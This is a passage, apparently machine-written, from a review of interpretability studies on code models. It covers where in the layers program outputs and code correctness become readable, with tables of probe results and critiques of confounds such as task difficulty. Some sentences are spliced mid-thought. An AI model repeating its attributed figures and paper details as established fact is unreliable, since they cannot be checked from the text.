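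*Hopping Too Late* (2024) reports a similar result for questions that require several facts in sequence. Copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that more layers could process it, corrected 32% to 66% of wrong answers.

The third row weakens this contrast, because it falls even more steeply for nested calls than for arithmetic. At depth 3, the model gives the right output for only about one in sixteen programs whose answer was usable at some layer. Some of these answers were probably never computed. If the two readouts change from digit to digit across layers, they can both land on the right one by chance, and the program then counts as overprocessed. A version of the table that required three consecutive correct layers would help.

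### The same updates with and without a loop

A programmer can write repeated updates as a loop or unroll them into separate statements. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) tested a partial version, which takes the last one or two passes out of a loop and places them after it. According to Chen and colleagues, this lowered accuracy more than any other rewrite in that study. They therefore compared complete loops with fully unrolled ones, as in this pair:

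```python
def g(n, p, q):
    u, v = p, q
    for i in range(n):
        u, v = v, u + 1
    return u
r = g(3, 2, 5)
```

```python
def g():
    u, v = 2, 5
    u, v = v, u + 1
    u, v = v, u + 1
    u, v = v, u + 1
    return u
r = g()
```

The loop and its unrolled version both update the pair from (2, 5) to (5, 3), then (3, 6), then (6, 4), and return 6. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the answer became readable at a similar depth for both forms, but it became usable more often for loops. The model resolved 35.5% of the loops and 28.0% of the unrolled versions. The difference was largest when each update changed two variables, as in this example.

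The two versions also differ in where the starting values appear. In the paper's example, as in this pair, the loop version receives them in the call, just before the question, while the unrolled version sets them at the top of the function. Because of the causal mask, the model's activations at the tokens inside the loop can't depend on those values, so the model has to do the whole calculation at the last few tokens. In the unrolled version, it could calculate intermediate values line by line. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of loop syntax from the effect of where the values appear.

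To find the source of the difference, Chen and colleagues examined 107 pairs with two variables. They number the layers from 0 to 27. The two runs were similar up to layer 21. After that, the right digit's score rose more in the loop run, and by layer 26 it was 2.76 higher than in the other run. At that layer, the feed-forward part added 1.35 to the loop run's advantage, and attention reduced it by 0.05.

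They then copied outputs from the loop run into the unrolled run for 70 pairs in which the model had got the unrolled version wrong.

| Copied output | Share of the score gap closed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, layers 25 and 26 | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
| Feed-forward, layer 26 | 59.8% | 1 of 70 |
| Attention, layer 26 | 10.9% | 0 of 70 |
| Feed-forward, layer 26, from an unrelated program | 29.5% | 0 of 70 |

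In the first row, closing 82.6% of the gap can still leave the answer wrong, because the gap measures only the right digit's score and the output also depends on the other digits' scores. For example, if the right digit scores 5 in the unrolled run and 6 in the loop run, closing 82.6% of the gap raises its score to about 5.8. A wrong digit that scores 7 in the unrolled run would still score higher.

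The late feed-forward layers clearly write much of the loop's advantage in the score for the right digit, but they explain few of the errors. Copying a layer's output from an unrelated program also closed half as much of the gap as copying the same layer's output from the matching loop. A stricter control would use an unrelated program with the same answer. If that closed as much of the gap as the matching loop did, the copied output would just be writing the digit, and the effect would have little to do with loops.

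### The limits of one-digit answers

One-digit answers make the two readouts easy to compare, since both choose among the same ten tokens, but they also make lucky guesses more likely. With 1,000 equally likely answers, the chance of at least one correct guess in ten layers would be 1% instead of 65%. Larger numbers would also appear less often in the code by coincidence.

Most values in real programs are strings, lists or longer numbers, which usually take several tokens to write. The model produces each token with access to the earlier ones, so the whole answer can't be read from a single vector. In a pilot with 200 two-digit answers, Chen and colleagues again found that the tens digit became readable before it became usable, as did the ones digit when the model had written the correct tens digit. A wrong tens digit disturbed the ones digit, and replacing it with the correct digit improved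 context-stripped decoding.

They also ran the models on 200 examples from CRUXEval, where Qwen2.5-Coder-7B predicted 50.5% of the outputs correctly. But they did not trace these answers through the layers, so the test supports only the ranking of the models. The closest evidence on real functions is less encouraging. Ravulapalli and Chadha could follow values in generated Python programs, but on benchmark functions their probe did no better than guessing among the values present.

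## Where program correctness becomes readable

To probe for correctness token by token, a researcher has to copy one label onto many tokens. In their study of coding agents, Silva and colleagues kept each label until the agent's next edit, as in this invented run of 60 steps:

| Steps | What the agent does | Label "passes the tests" |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | Reads the original code | no |
| 20–39 | Makes an edit that fails, then looks for the error | no |
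| 40–60 | Makes an edit that works, then checks it | yes |

The median run in the study has 36,000 tokens, so thousands of tokens can share a label from one evaluation. A probe can often predict such a label without detecting anything about the code. If the agent usually succeeds on easy tasks, the probe only needs to detect that a task is easy. Prompt length can help too, because harder tasks may need longer descriptions. The programming language can also help if code fails more often in one language than in another.

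A probe could also use the agent's progress to predict the label. The original code almost always fails the tests, since otherwise there would be nothing to fix. If 40% of the tokens came before the first edit and half of the later tokens had the label "yes", a probe that detected only whether the agent had edited the code yet would have an AUC of 0.79. Shuffled labels, the control in this study, can't reveal whether a probe relies on such clues.

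### Four properties at five depths

The study covers 22,714 runs on 1,231 tasks from two benchmarks. SWE-Bench-Verified uses Python, and SWE-Bench-Pro adds three other languages. The agents ran on two 40-block models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Silva and colleagues saved the vector of every fifth generated token at layers 1, 11, 21, 31 and 40. They put all runs of a task in the same data split. The table gives the AUC for predicting whether the current code passes its tests.

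| Model and benchmark | Layer 1 | Layer 11 | Layer 21 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna, Verified | 0.591 | 0.705 | 0.727 | 0.705 | 0.649 |
| Laguna, Pro | 0.587 | 0.692 | 0.732 | 0.712 | 0.673 |
| Qwen, Verified | 0.648 | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.828 | 0.751 |
| Qwen, Pro | 0.664 | 0.797 | 0.825 | 0.832 | 0.777 |

The probes for fewer failing tests and for newly broken tests also did best at layer 21 or 31, with AUCs of up to 0.84 and 0.79.

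Measurements at five layers locate each peak only roughly. If each curve has a single peak, Laguna's lies between layers 12 and 30 and Qwen's between layers 22 and 39, so both models could peak at the same layer. Most of the improvement comes well before the peak, with 72% to 88% of the AUC gain from layer 1 to the best layer reached by layer 11. If emergence depth were defined as the first layer to reach half of that gain, it would fall somewhere in layers 2 to 11, roughly the first quarter of the network.

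The pattern was different for whether the code parses or compiles. On SWE-Bench-Verified, the best AUC was only 0.57 for Laguna and 0.59 for Qwen. Silva and colleagues attribute these low scores to the labels, over 92% of which are positive. This imbalance leaves a probe with few failures to learn from, though it does not lower the AUC by itself.

On SWE-Bench-Pro, where 52% to 57% of the labels are positive, the best AUC was 0.78 for Laguna and 0.74 for Qwen. The AUCs were already 0.76 and 0.73 at layer 1, which suggests that the probes relied on something simple, such as the programming language. For example, if 80% of the labels were positive in one half of the data and 30% in the other, a probe that only detected which half a sample came from would reach an AUC of 0.75. The probes also failed to transfer between the benchmarks, with AUCs of 0.45 to 0.56. Reliance on the programming language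 would explain this, because the language can't distinguish between samples when all the code is in Python.

The probes for passing the tests did transfer between benchmarks. At their best layers, they scored 0.65 and 0.67 on the other benchmark for Laguna, and 0.77 and 0.78 for Qwen, so they can't depend entirely on the details of one benchmark. However, they could still rely on task difficulty or the agent's progress, because both benchmarks have easy and hard tasks and start the agent with code that fails. The agents attempted each task up to ten times, so a stricter test could compare only runs of the same task at similar steps. This would hold difficulty, language and progress nearly constant.

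### Do the vectors foresee later edits?

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the label *k* steps later, for *k* up to 50. They report that the probes predict the outcome of edits up to about 25 steps in advance, and call this the agent's "latent programming horizon". For passing the tests, the best AUCs for Laguna were approximately:

| Steps ahead | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
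| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

A later label can describe the same edit as the current one, because edits are infrequent. The median run has two edits in about 50 steps, and 38% of runs have at most one. In the invented run, the label at step 55 still describes the edit from step 40, so a probe that reads the label at step 45 would also predict the label at step 55.

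The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, the label *k* steps later equals the current one with probability *q*, and the probe's score depends only on the current label. If $A_k$ is the AUC for the label *k* steps later, then

$$A_k = 0.5 + (2q - 1)(A_0 - 0.5)$$

The fall from 0.82 to 0.65 on SWE-Bench-Pro requires labels to stay the same with probability *q* = 0.73, and the fall from 0.77 to 0.55 on SWE-Bench-Verified requires *q* = 0.59. With so few edits, labels could easily stay the same that often, so a probe with no information about future edits could produce both results.

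The paper does not control for this, because Silva and colleagues did not compare the probes with a prediction from the current label or separately test the cases in which the label changes. They did run two checks, which show that the decline does not come from a changing sample. In the first, they used the same tokens for every value of *k*, which meant leaving out the last 50 steps of each run. In the second, they used many more runs and found the same pattern for *k* up to 15.

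The vectors still contain information correlated with later success. Task difficulty could explain much of this correlation, especially the AUC of 0.60 at 50 steps, because difficulty stays the same throughout a run. A better test would use only tokens at which the code currently fails, and check whether the probe can separate runs of the same task whose code passes 25 steps later from runs whose code still fails. A good score would be evidence that the model represents whether the code will pass later.

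### Correctness before the model has written any code

Di Cicco's probe read the prompt before the model had written anything, so its AUC of 0.881 can't come from errors in the code.

To test whether prompt length explains the result, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to each coordinate of the hidden state as a function of length and subtracted it:

$$r_{ij} = h_{ij} - (a_j + b_j n_i)$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is coordinate *j* for task *i*, and $n_i$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. A probe trained on the remainders $r_{ij}$ had an AUC of 0.842, compared with 0.657 for a prediction from length alone. Subtracting a linear fit does not remove any nonlinear effect of length, but three nonlinear models that used only length had AUCs no higher than 0.657, so length is a small part of the signal.

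Task difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation, and Di Cicco did not control for it. The tasks come from the easy, medium and hard tiers of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. Suppose each tier had a third of the tasks, and the model solved 85% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium and 5% of the hard, for an overall rate of 40%, as in the experiment. Predicting correctness from the tier alone would then give an AUC of 0.87.

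The model's attempts at repair also suggest that the label mostly describes the task. When the first attempt failed, the model received the error message and could try four more times, but it solved only 20 of the 266 tasks. The probe may therefore predict whether this model can solve a task rather than whether a particular program is correct. Di Cicco also limited each attempt to 1,024 tokens, so the probe could score better by detecting tasks that need a long answer.

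*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) compares probes at the start and end of an answer. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, the AUC was 0.86 at the first token of the response and 0.90 at the last token of the code. About 90% of the advantage over chance was therefore already available at the first token. The probes were nonlinear and read only the final layer, so they don't show the depth at which correctness becomes readable.

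### Comparing solutions to the same task

Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared solutions to the same task, so difficulty and prompt length couldn't help a probe choose between them. Using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each task, subtracted one hidden state from the other at the last token, and took the direction in which these differences varied most. They tested whether this direction could be used to pick the correct solution from four candidates.

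On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that use software libraries, the direction picked the correct solution in 50% to 56% of cases, compared with 27.5% for a random choice. On the simpler HumanEval, it did so in 41% to 61% of cases, compared with 30.6%. The researchers chose the layer on separate validation tasks in each round of testing, so these scores do not describe a single fixed depth.

Another weakness of the pairs is that the correct solution was always the benchmark's reference solution, while language models wrote the incorrect ones. A direction that detects the style of reference solutions would therefore pass the test. The styles clearly differ, because choosing the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability succeeded in only 5% to 6% of BigCodeBench tasks, far less often than chance.

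In a second experiment, Ribeiro and Devanbu removed this difference by ranking ten solutions that each model had written itself. The last three columns show how often the top-ranked solution was correct on BigCodeBench.

| Model | Reference chosen from four | Own solutions, direction from BigCodeBench | Own solutions, direction from synthetic tasks | Own solutions, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
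| Mistral | 51.1% | 1.4% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 54.4% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| CodeLlama | 50.3% | 0.8% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| OpenCoder | 56.3% | 6.8% | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The direction from BigCodeBench did worse than a random choice for all four models. The direction from synthetic tasks, for which a single language model wrote both the correct and the incorrect solutions, did better than a random choice for three. We would expect this if the BigCodeBench direction had partly captured style. However, the numbers are small, since 1.4% of the 367 test tasks is only five. On HumanEval, the benchmark's own direction raised Qwen2.5-Coder's result from 64.5% with a random choice to 85.1%, but lowered OpenCoder's from 76.9% to 63.6%.

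Ribeiro and colleagues removed the difference in style by making incorrect programs from the reference solution. They changed one detail, such as replacing `+` with `-`, and kept only the programs that failed the tests. On BigCodeBench, a direction fitted to these pairs separated new pairs with 83.3% accuracy, but it picked the correct solution from four independent candidates in only 19.6% of cases, below the 25% expected from guessing. A direction fitted to the benchmark's original pairs picked correctly in 56.7% of cases. On HumanEval the gap between the two directions was much smaller, at 47.6% and 52.8% respectively.

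Perhaps the score is below chance because the direction detects details that look out of place. A changed operator stands out in an otherwise sensible program, but a model's own wrong solution can look natural.

The choice of layer accounted for part of the failure. When Ribeiro and colleagues chose the layer using BigCodeBench candidates instead of the edited pairs, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 32.9%. The best layer for detecting a single edit was therefore not the best for comparing independent solutions, so the best depth for reading correctness depends on which incorrect programs the researcher uses.

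The best readout position also differed between benchmarks. With one version of the prompt and directions fitted to the original pairs, averaging over the response gave 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, compared with 48% to 54% at the last token. On HumanEval, the last token gave 65% to 75% and averaging gave 50% to 64%.

### Finding the faulty line

Labeling each line separately avoids applying one verdict to a whole program. Klassert had another language model repair failing LiveCodeBench solutions with as few changes as possible, kept the first repair that passed the tests, and labeled the lines it changed as faulty. In a manual check of 100 samples, the labels matched the location of the bug in nearly 90%.

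The AUC for identifying faulty lines across correct and incorrect programs was 0.72 to 0.76. Task difficulty can still raise this AUC, because every line of a correct program is labelled "correct". For Qwen3-Coder, hard tasks made up 42% of the failing programs but only 17% of the full set. Failing programs were also longer, averaging 185 tokens compared with 133 for the full set.

Ranking the lines within a failing program removes both clues. The table shows how often the top-ranked lines included at least one faulty line.

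| Model | First line, probe | First line, random | Top three, probe | Top three, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 62% | 38% | 81% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 49% | 19% | 71% | 38% |

Random ranking does so well for Qwen3-Coder because the repairs changed 42% of the lines in its failing programs. The probe's advantage over random ranking is large for both models, and it can't come from task difficulty or program length.

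The probe's advantage could still come partly from line length. The probe scored every token and gave each line the score of its most suspicious token, so longer lines had more chances of a high score. They are also more likely to contain a change. Ranking lines by length alone would show how much of the advantage this explains. Like Klassert's other probes, this one was nonlinear and read only the final layer, so it does not show where in the network a fault becomes linearly readable.
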